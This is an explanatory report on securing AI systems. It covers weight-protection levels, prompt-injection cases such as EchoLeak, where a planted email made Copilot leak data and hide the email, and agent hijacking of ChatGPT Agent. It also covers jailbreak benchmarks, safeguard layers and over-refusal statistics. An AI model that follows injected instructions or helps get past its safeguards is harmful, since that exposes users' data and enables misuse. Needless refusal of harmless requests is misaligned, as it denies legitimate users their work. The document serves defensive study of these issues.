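| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures that also hinder tampering | Measures aimed mainly at theft |
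|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Access controls, access logs, backups | Encryption of stored weights |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Logging of all sensitive operations, secure software development | Tracking copies of the weights |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people, comparison of machines with a known good configuration, an insider threat programme | Tools that let staff use the weights without copying them |
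| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware protection for logs, a strict list of permitted programs, verified origins for all software | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated networks, software only from in-house or extremely reliable sources | Constant response times, which give less away about the model |

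RAND first includes measures against insiders at SL3, although it considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. These measures also work against outsiders who pose as employees. RAND describes how a breach at the password company LastPass began with an old flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer.

Protection against theft doesn't always prevent tampering. Leading models take up terabytes, so limiting how fast data can leave the building can make stealing them impractical. But that limit doesn't stop an insider from altering a system prompt, which might take only a sentence. RAND's overview of the levels also doesn't specifically require companies to sign checkpoints or review changes to system prompts. A company could therefore meet RAND's goals for protecting weights and still be vulnerable to the kind of tampering that happened to Grok.

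RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND describes its lists as a guide for security teams, not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

### Work towards SL5

In 2024 RAND said that SL5 was not yet achievable. Its later report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), adapts the five levels to the methods behind AI models but, like the 2024 report, concentrates on keeping secrets. Other work has begun to cover tampering. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the first author of the 2024 report, proposes a US national programme to protect AI systems from malicious modification and sabotage as well as theft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes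 an effort by AI companies, data centre operators and national security specialists whose aims include preventing the manipulation of AI systems.

That task force produced the draft by Thiergart and colleagues. The attacker imagined in the draft is roughly equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft makes integrity an explicit goal alongside confidentiality and availability. Systems with direct access to the weights would run only code that the developer has tested and signed, and nobody could type new code into them directly. Processors would reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature. At least one person from the top vetting tier would have to take part in approving any operation on the weights.

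The draft mainly covers measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware, so that developers could reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Some of the hardware does not exist yet. On Nvidia's Blackwell processors, for example, the features that isolate memory and verify code depend on a separate processor in the host computer, while the draft calls for the AI chip to control them itself. According to the draft, the best available ways of detecting poisoned data are also not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

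The proposed SL5 network's main limitation for models already in public use is that it has no outside connections. It is for developing, training and using models inside the company, but a model that serves customers has to accept requests from the internet. RAND also said that more research was needed to run such models at SL5. An attacker who could not tamper with the coding assistant during training could still try to swap it after it left the isolated network, so the developer would have to repeat the signature checks on the public servers and protect the system prompt there too.

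### Where developers stand in 2026

*Closing the AI Security Gap* judges that the leading AI companies are roughly at SL3. It also finds some SL4 measures in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, including a list of programs allowed to run, which should make tampering harder. Anthropic also limits outgoing data, mainly to protect against theft, but it enforces the limit through the network, whereas SL4 calls for hardware. According to the essay, OpenAI may be taking similar steps, though less information about them is public.

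This estimate is one writer's judgement, not the result of an inspection. The same essay says that recent lapses at Anthropic, including the access to Mythos Preview, point to a low baseline of security. SL3 calls for suppliers to be about as secure as the developer, so the contractor incident gives some reason to doubt that Anthropic fully met that level at the time. Even a sound SL3 rating would cover theft but not how well a company protects its system prompts and serving code.

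*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. Seven companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who might notice an executive bypassing the controls.

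These scores measure what companies commit to in writing, so a company with good security and a vague policy would score badly. Stelling and colleagues define the information security part of a policy as preventing theft or a model's escape from the company's systems. A high score on that part would therefore be weak evidence that a company can prevent tampering with a deployed model.

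## Hidden instructions in the material a model reads

An attacker with no access to a developer's systems can still put instructions in text that the model will later read. This is called prompt injection, and it resembles an older attack, SQL injection. Programmers know how to stop SQL injection, but nobody has found an equivalent cure for language models. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the NCSC published in December 2025.

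A programmer can send a database its command and a customer's text separately, and the database engine will never run the text as a command. Language models have no such separation between instructions and data. Suppose a recruiter asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. The developer can label the CV as data, but because the label is also just text, it only makes the model less likely to follow the hidden instruction.

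A chatbot that follows such an instruction gives a bad answer, but an agent can act on it. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarises a review of agent security by OWASP, a non-profit that tracks software weaknesses. It describes what the developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. When an agent has all three, an attacker may need only one hidden instruction to steal data. The bank's coding assistant has all three if it can read private code, open public bug reports and send web requests.

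Browsing lets anyone who can publish a web page attack an agent. As Anthropic points out, one malicious page can compromise every agent that reads it, so the attacker does not need to choose a victim. If the agent has memory, a planted instruction can also outlast the conversation where the agent read it. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports that four research teams broke agents in four ways within ten days, one of them through poisoned memory.

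### From a planted email to leaked data

The best-documented case in a commercial product is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a company's emails and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how it worked.

The attacker sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business correspondence but contains instructions for Copilot. The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Later, when the employee asks Copilot about a confidential project, Copilot retrieves the email along with the relevant files. Its answer includes a hidden link containing confidential details, and the employee's software automatically loads the link, which sends those details to the attacker. Copilot also follows an instruction not to mention the email, so the employee sees at most what looks like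 a broken image.

Aim's researchers got past Microsoft's classifier for detecting injected instructions, its filter for removing outside links and its list of websites that the software could contact. Microsoft deployed a full fix in May and published an advisory on 11 June. It rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, although the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

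Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system. The product was in production, but the only known attackers were the researchers, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

*Compositional Threat Analysis* describes a similar flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, where a planted email could make the agent send out data from the user's inbox. The data was sent from the agent's servers, so a company could lose it without any trace in the user's browser or on the company's devices.

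### The CAISI test of ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, which could operate a web browser, run commands and reach connected services such as Google Drive, according to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's published report on the model and its safety tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests AI models, had early access to the product and attacked it after release.

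OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two conventional security vulnerabilities in an agent product. CAISI's team at first thought the product's other protections made them useless to an attacker. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, a prompt injection that takes control of what an agent does, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during the session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

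This is OpenAI's own account, and it does not give the number of attempts behind the 50% figure. Still, the test shows why an auditor should examine the model and the software around it together. Testing only the model would not have found the two vulnerabilities, and someone checking only the software might have dismissed them.

### Success rates in 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan with AI developers, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and succeeded at least once against every model. They could see how an agent responded and try again. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final answer concealed this from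 the user. For example, an agent might mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

The table compares these results with tests of newer models in Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 and in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Gray Swan supplied the fixed attacks and the automated tool for the coding and computer-use tests.

| Test | Model | Could the attacker adapt? | Attempts | Result |
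|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public competition | 13 models | Yes | About 272,000 in total | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model |
| 1,130 fixed attacks | Claude Opus 5 | No | 15 | 2.0% chance of at least one success |
| 1,130 fixed attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15 | 20.0% chance of at least one success |
| 1,810 fixed attacks | GPT-6 Astra | No | 15 | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
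| 1,810 fixed attacks | GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 15 | 27.0% chance of at least one success |
| Coding | Claude Opus 5 | Only against earlier models | 200 per scenario | 0.56% of attempts, in 13 of 40 scenarios |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 5 | Yes | 200 per scenario | 0.54% of attempts, in 1 of 14 scenarios |

The 2.0% figure for Opus 5 and the 8.5% figure for Astra are not directly comparable. The Opus 5 results are for the model without Anthropic's extra safeguards, while the Astra result includes OpenAI's. The two sets of fixed attacks also differ, and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the larger one.

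A low success rate per attempt offers limited protection if the attacker can keep trying. In the coding test, only about 45 of 8,000 attempts (0.56%) succeeded, but they broke a third of the scenarios. In an older result, which VentureBeat reported in February 2026, a single attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them.

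In a restricted coding environment, the same model had a perfect score over 200 attempts. But a later model, Opus 4.8, failed in 23 of the 40 scenarios in Anthropic's July coding test, so a perfect score may be due more to a weak test than to the model's resistance to manipulation.

Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders, so a bank's choice of model could depend on which test it used. With Gray Swan's fixed attacks, the chance that an attack succeeded within 15 attempts was 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In OpenAI's own test of indirect attacks, Luna did best, at 2.94%, and Sol worst, at 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

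Dziemian and colleagues regard their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could read the whole conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers often have to guess. However, Dziemian and colleagues may have underestimated how good attackers can become. OpenAI recreated the competition to test GPT-Red, a model it built to attack other models. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers.

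### Training and filtering

Some defences are meant to stop the model from following hidden instructions. OpenAI has GPT-Red attack its models during training, so that they learn to ignore malicious instructions and still finish the task. By OpenAI's measure, resistance to indirect attacks rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. OpenAI also used GPT-Red for that measurement, so part of the gain may come from familiarity with one attacker. The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks is better evidence that the training helps more generally.

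*Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports on research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of the same attack repeated, so the number of attacks in a test is also a poor guide to the test's quality.

Developers can also put filters around the model. Anthropic uses what it calls probes to inspect web pages, files and other material before the model acts on them. In some products, a second filter blocks dangerous actions the model tries to take, so an attack has to get past both. With probes switched on, the number of coding scenarios in which Opus 5 failed fell from 13 to 4. But for Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, the number rose from 8 to 11, although the share of attack attempts that succeeded fell slightly.

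Some filters work much better than others. In a late-2025 browser test with an adaptive attacker and 100 attempts per environment, Anthropic measured an attack success rate of 8.0% against Opus 4.5 without added safeguards. The company's older safeguards lowered the rate only to 7.6%, while improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. David C is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction.

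### Whether the flaw can ever be removed

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. Language models have no built-in distinction between instructions and data, and training and labelling are attempts to impose one. He compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that has powers an attacker lacks and can be tricked into using them on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable" and says that one may be a poor choice for a system whose owner can't accept the remaining risk.

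OpenAI has said much the same. *OpenAI’s Outlook on AI Browser Security Is Bleak*, Gizmodo's report on a December 2025 post by the company, compares prompt injection to online scams, which also never go away completely.

The best reply is that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios this year, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) accepts that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general but says that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases.

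Willison (2026) agrees that training has made attacks much harder but advises against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage. He was commenting on a case in which 6,000 attempts had failed, and he noted that a more skilled attacker might still succeed. Even if those attempts were a fair sample of future attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about one in 2,000. At that rate, about 500 of every million malicious emails would succeed.

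David C's argument shows that no number of failed attacks can prove a model safe, but not that the attacks' success rate must stay above any particular level. A very low rate may be good enough for an assistant that suggests restaurants, but a bank that lets an assistant move money needs some protection that still works when the model has been fooled.

### Limiting what a deceived model can do

The other family of defences limits the harm done by the attacks that succeed. Meta's "Rule of Two", as Help Net Security describes it, lets an agent have any two parts of Willison's trifecta without supervision but requires human approval for all three. The bank could let its coding assistant read private code and public bug reports but block its internet access, so that a hidden instruction could not make it send the code to a stranger.

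A hidden instruction could still make the assistant write a security hole into the login page. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, says researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the three properties. He says such rules help reduce damage but are not complete defences.

Lists of approved commands can also fail. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let an attacker tamper with the environment where commands ran. Approved commands then ran the attacker's code, and Cursor did not ask the user for permission because the commands were on the list.

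David C favours a stricter rule: a model that reads someone's text has only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to any tool the bank would not give the stranger. According to The Record, the person who proposed this rule conceded that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, tries to keep more of those capabilities. It uses two language models and an ordinary program called an interpreter. Suppose an engineer asks the bank's assistant to summarise a bug report and email the summary to a team leader:

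1. The first model sees the engineer's request but not the bug report. It writes a short program that fetches the report, has it summarised and sends the summary to the team leader.
2. The interpreter runs this program. When it needs to extract something from the report, it passes the text to the second model, which has no access to tools.
3. The interpreter attaches a record to each piece of data, showing where it came from and who may read it.
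4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these records against fixed rules and allows or refuses the action.

If the report contains an instruction to send the bank's passwords to an outside address, the second model may be fooled, but it can't send anything or add a step to the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the attacker can only change the value of some data, such as the summary or a recipient's address taken from the report. The records are there to address this remaining risk. If the engineer had asked the assistant to send a confidential file to an address in the report, the interpreter could refuse because the owner of that address isn't allowed to read the file.

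*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all prompt injections on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the loss of usefulness as "comparatively modest" and likely to shrink as models get better at writing plans. In a real company, the loss would depend on the work. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps are clear in advance, but it is less suited to an engineer's request to "do whatever this bug report recommends", which requires the assistant to take instructions from untrusted text.

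CaMeL also can't guarantee that a summary is accurate. A poisoned manual might lead the coding assistant to write insecure code without taking any forbidden action, so the bank would still need to review the code.

A simpler safeguard is to have the model ask the user for confirmation. OpenAI gives Astra a policy that lists when it must get the user's approval, for example before certain purchases. In simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the policy reduced the share of tasks with a harmful outcome from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks did not fall.

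These tests measured unintended harm in general, so they are only indirect evidence about prompt injection. The policy also consists of instructions to the model, and a successful injection might override them. A payment system that refuses any transfer without the user's approval is safer, because it doesn't rely on the model to ask. Even then, a user who sees dozens of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

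### What a standard can demand

A standard can require a developer to limit the damage from prompt injection, but it can't reasonably require proof that injection will never work. David C suggests treating the worst case as whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. An auditor could test the limit by assuming the attack has succeeded, sending harmful commands to the tools in the model's place, and checking that the surrounding software blocks them. The result would remain useful as new attacks appeared, as long as the tools and permissions stayed the same.

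Testing the model is still worthwhile, but tests should let the attacker adapt. A good report would give the number of attempts, the share of scenarios broken, and results with and without safeguards. It would also count distinct attacks, for the reason Zorz gives. Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some of these figures, though practice varies. VentureBeat singled out the Opus 4.8 system card for separating results by type of use, which other developers had not done.

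Repair times vary widely. OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI found in one business day. It received the report of ShadowLeak in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which leaked data if the user clicked on a link. Researchers found it in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it in July. One deadline for all repairs might be unrealistic, but a standard could set a short deadline for disabling the vulnerable feature and a longer one for fixing it. It could also require the company to tell affected customers and to publish the details once it is safe to do so.

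### Dividing the work between developer and deployer

Only the model developer can change how the model is trained, so the developer should be responsible for improving and testing its resistance to hidden instructions. The developer should also tell business customers which safeguards are part of the model and which exist only in its own products. Anthropic, for example, always runs its Cowork product with probes. NeuralTrust, a security vendor, says that Anthropic advises firms building on its models to add safeguards comparable to its own. If the bank built its assistant on Opus 5 without such safeguards, the relevant coding result would be 13 broken scenarios out of 40, rather than 4.

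The deployer, meaning the firm that builds the model into a product, decides what the model may read and do. Its duties therefore include restricting permissions, separating untrusted text, keeping logs and requiring approval for serious actions. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain*, for example, researchers at Rein Security say that an unnamed retailer filtered requests in its assistant's main chat more strictly than those in the search field, so an attacker could use the search field to avoid the stricter filter. Rein sells security products, but if its account is right, the retailer was responsible for fixing this.

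Deployers also choose which outside tools to connect. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a package that connects agents to other software. Its publisher released fifteen clean versions before adding a line that stole data. A check at installation would have missed this, so deployers also have to review updates.

The bank may be neither the developer nor the deployer. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, and its customers did not have to do anything. A company that buys a finished assistant can limit which files the assistant can access, but it depends on the seller to fix vulnerabilities, so its contract should set a deadline for repairs.

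## Users who get a model past its safeguards

Users are usually the victims of prompt injections, but a user who jailbreaks a model is the attacker, and the people harmed may never have used the model. For example, someone with a stolen login to a bank's coding assistant might ask it for software that breaks into hospital computer systems. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), defines misuse safeguards as technical measures that stop users from eliciting harmful information or actions.

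Some defences against prompt injection do little to stop jailbreaks. Asking users to confirm an action is pointless when they want the harm. Limiting the model's tools also helps less, because the answer itself may be dangerous, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. The attacker controls the whole request and can reword it after each refusal. But the attacker normally needs an account, so the developer can record the attempts and ban the user.

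### What each layer catches

Leading developers use several safeguards together, so that an attack that gets past one may fail at the next. Refusal training, which teaches the model to decline dangerous requests, stops users who ask plainly but is less effective against those who disguise the request.

Classifiers check the model from outside. They can screen requests to stop known attacks before the model answers, and screen answers to catch harmful text even if the request looked innocent. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a newer kind, the activation classifier, which monitors the model's internal activity as it writes. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the answer while another check determines whether to block it. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, to make it less likely that both will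 miss the same thing.

Account monitoring looks for suspicious patterns across many conversations. It may be too slow to prevent one dangerous answer, but OpenAI expects serious attackers to need many. The company thinks that someone making a biological weapon would probably need repeated help with problems at different steps, and that a serious cyberattack would take dozens to hundreds of exchanges.

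With verified access, the developer reserves the most sensitive capabilities for people it has vetted, such as security teams, and can be stricter with everyone else. This relies on knowing who the user is, so it fails if a criminal gets a vetted user's login.

Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on a wide range of harmful requests. In an early test against novel biological threats, OpenAI's safeguards caught 93.5% of its testers' key prompts. If each prompt had an independent 6.5% chance of getting through, an attacker who needed five answers in a row would succeed less than once in 800,000 tries. But the chances aren't independent with a universal jailbreak, because one that gets the first prompt through will probably work for the other four.

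### A standard that a model can fail

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. In July 2026 the non-profit research group FAR.AI published an attempt at a common standard that covers more than biology. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) sets out version 1.0 of this Minimal Standard for Safeguards and reports tests of models from four developers against it.

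The standard requires "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" that prevent known or easily discovered jailbreaks from reliably producing usable help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, or with cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say developers can meet it with defences that others have already publicly described and deployed.

To build a test, researchers collected 67 jailbreak components, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online communities. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced attacker on their team chose another 500.

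They then wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 for each domain. Half were technical requests with little legitimate use, and half were openly malicious. Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so they used three rounds:

1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain and advanced in that domain if at least half succeeded.
2. The survivors faced 24 new requests, again with a 50% threshold.
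3. Those that remained faced all 72. A combination that succeeded on at least 75% counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

An answer counted as a success only if automated graders found it compliant, relevant and sufficiently detailed. The table gives the results for each developer's newest model in the test.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by an expert | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
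|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs are for an attacker with FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend. The older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. A newer model is not always safer. Expert-chosen attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four domains.

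According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), governments could make the standard a condition of buying AI systems. It would suit that purpose fairly well, because a failure is clear and the developer can't blame it on an obscure attack. A pass is weaker evidence, because even if no universal jailbreak is found among 1,000 random combinations, up to about 0.3% of all combinations could still work, or some 300,000 out of 100 million.

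The graders also undercounted successful attacks. When the researchers checked 600 answers by hand, the graders had wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks but missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73% and wouldn't count as universal. In biology, where the graders missed a third of successes, even a perfect jailbreak would score 67%. The misses can't have been that even, since the test found universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3. Still, finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than it appears. The difference between the top and bottom pairs of models is much too large for these misses to explain.

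The 75% threshold also excludes jailbreaks that work half the time, which might be enough for an attacker who needs only a few answers.

Version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which Timm and colleagues acknowledge can be especially effective against the best-defended models. It tests models in chat but not as agents with tools. It scores the model's replies without checking whether the instructions in them would work in a laboratory, or whether the company would notice the attacker and close the account.

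### How long an expert needs

AISI's human testers adapt their attacks. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that for certain kinds of malicious request, one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from around the time of GPT-5, the head of AISI's attack team said the latest models from some companies took about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Times for a single model also varied with the request, because companies had concentrated on preventing a few kinds of misuse. Jailbreaks for requests outside those areas could take only ten minutes.

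AISI's results in 2026 show that strong safeguards still fail against skilled people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), AISI found a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder reports that it worked on every malicious request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards and said the final version blocked all the serious jailbreaks that testers had confirmed, but AISI could not verify this. When Timm and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 about two months later, they found no universal jailbreaks. OpenAI's repairs may have worked, or FAR.AI's fixed set of attacks may have been easier to resist.

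AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 too, in every round of testing before launch and some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent's account of OpenAI's system card. The jailbroken model also seemed to keep its hacking ability. OpenAI fixed the specific attacks, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. GPT-5.6 Sol then passed FAR.AI's test with no universal jailbreaks found, which is a good reason to treat passing the standard as a minimum, as its name suggests, and not as proof that a model is secure.

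Expert hours are an imperfect measure. They depend on the team's skill and its experience attacking earlier models, so work that takes AISI six hours could take an amateur weeks. The time may also fall suddenly if someone automates the work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. It is one of the adaptive attacks that FAR.AI left out.

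A standard could use both kinds of test. Fixed attacks are cheap enough to run on every release, while a set number of hours of expert testing would show how well the model resists someone who learns from its refusals. The experts should test the version customers will get, and test again if the developer changes the safeguards.

### Preparing for the test

If a test uses a fixed list of attacks, a developer could train its model to resist those attacks and leave it almost as vulnerable to new ones. FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted report before publication, so their next scores will partly measure how well they have fixed weaknesses they already know about.

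Such patches have some value, because known jailbreaks are the ones an amateur is most likely to copy. FAR.AI has also held back some attacks and plans to revise the standard as new ones appear. The huge number of possible combinations makes it hard to prepare for each one.

Keeping the test prompts private reduces the problem further. But a company that hosts its own model can see the prompts when a tester sends them, so the tester has to replace them regularly. Publishing separate scores for public and private attacks would also help. If a model does much better against the public attacks, its developer probably prepared for them.

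Another way to test safeguards is to use an attacker that played no part in the model's training. In OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests for GPT-6 Astra, half of the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. OpenAI also used attackers that changed their approach over several turns, and Astra resisted these better than earlier models had. This suggests that the improvement did not come only from memorisation, although OpenAI designed and ran the tests itself.

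Even good private tests can be too short. Gray Swan found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. As with prompt injection, results after a single attempt are not enough to judge a safeguard.

### When safeguards block legitimate work

FAR.AI's standard does not penalise a model for refusing harmless requests. A model that refused every question would pass, but it would be useless to a vaccine researcher or a security engineer at a bank. Their fields are especially difficult because defenders often need the same knowledge as attackers. Even the experts who reviewed FAR.AI's technical requests disagreed about whether some of those on chemistry and explosives had legitimate uses.

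OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those for earlier models, but acknowledges that they can hinder legitimate users. When this happens, ChatGPT offers to retry the request on a less capable model.

The company's tests of biology prompts show the trade-off in the model's own refusals:

| Model | Safe response to severe requests | Safe response to dual-use requests | No needless refusal of harmless requests |
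|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.0% | 92.1% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.1% | 95.5% | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.8% | 92.6% | 91.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.3% | 91.1% | 98.9% |

GPT-5.4 was the safest on dangerous requests but needlessly refused about three in ten harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol refused about one in ninety harmless requests but gave slightly more unsafe answers. GPT-5.5 was nearly as safe as GPT-5.4 on the severe requests and far more useful, so a model can gain usefulness with little loss of safety on those requests. These figures don't include requests that the classifiers block, so a biologist using the finished product could be refused more often.

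Safeguards also take computing power. OpenAI's automated searches for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip, or about 80 years. Classifiers add computation to every conversation they check, although OpenAI's two-step design should limit this because the additional check runs only after the activation classifier raises an alarm.

A standard can discourage excessive caution by also testing how models respond to harmless requests. The FORTRESS benchmark from Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, gives each model one score for potentially harmful answers and another for refusing harmless prompts, so a model that refused everything would score badly on the second. FAR.AI could add a similar limit to a later version.

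Verified access deals with requests that are dangerous in the wrong hands. OpenAI lets ordinary users ask for help with security education, debugging and finding flaws in code under human direction, but reserves the most sensitive cyber capabilities for vetted defenders. Astra can also apply stricter rules to accounts that OpenAI considers high-risk. A student or an independent researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large bank with a security team, so a standard that relies on verified access should also require clear criteria, quick decisions and a way to appeal.

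### Models that anyone can download

Most of these safeguards no longer apply once a developer releases a model's weights. Users can run an open-weight model on their own computers, without classifiers, account monitoring or identity checks. They can fine-tune it to remove its refusals, and the developer can't recall or repair downloaded copies.

FAR.AI tested only models that companies host themselves, where the developer can add protection around the model. To build the test, it used open-weight models, which can be run without that protection. A jailbroken version of one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, generated harmful requests and sample answers. FAR.AI also used open-weight models to rate the technical requests, because proprietary ones frequently refused.

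Refusal training alone would be a weak substitute for the missing layers. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of attempts on the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreaks for the same model with all its safeguards running. The two tests used different attacks, so the comparison is only approximate.

For open-weight models, the important decision comes before release. A standard could require the developer to let a skilled team remove the model's refusals and then measure how much it helps with weapons or cyberattacks. If it helps too much, the developer would have to keep the weights private or remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, for example by filtering the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering was effective and selective for open-weight models of proteins, but might not survive fine-tuning. The test should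 therefore include an attempt to teach the model what the filter removed.

Rules that covered only hosted models would give limited protection. AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, attackers who can't get past a hosted model's safeguards may need to wait only about half a year for a similar model without those safeguards.

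Many companies also host open-weight models for their own customers. They can restore the missing safeguards by adding classifiers and monitoring accounts. FAR.AI's test could then apply to the finished service, and the hosting company would be responsible for passing it.

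## What the published security standards require

FAR.AI's standard measures how well a model resists jailbreaks. Most other security standards cover more kinds of attack but measure less. They specify which records a company should keep, who may change a model and what to test before release. If the bank required its supplier to meet one of these standards, the bank's protection would depend heavily on which one it chose, and several of the best known are still drafts.

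### Who writes the standards

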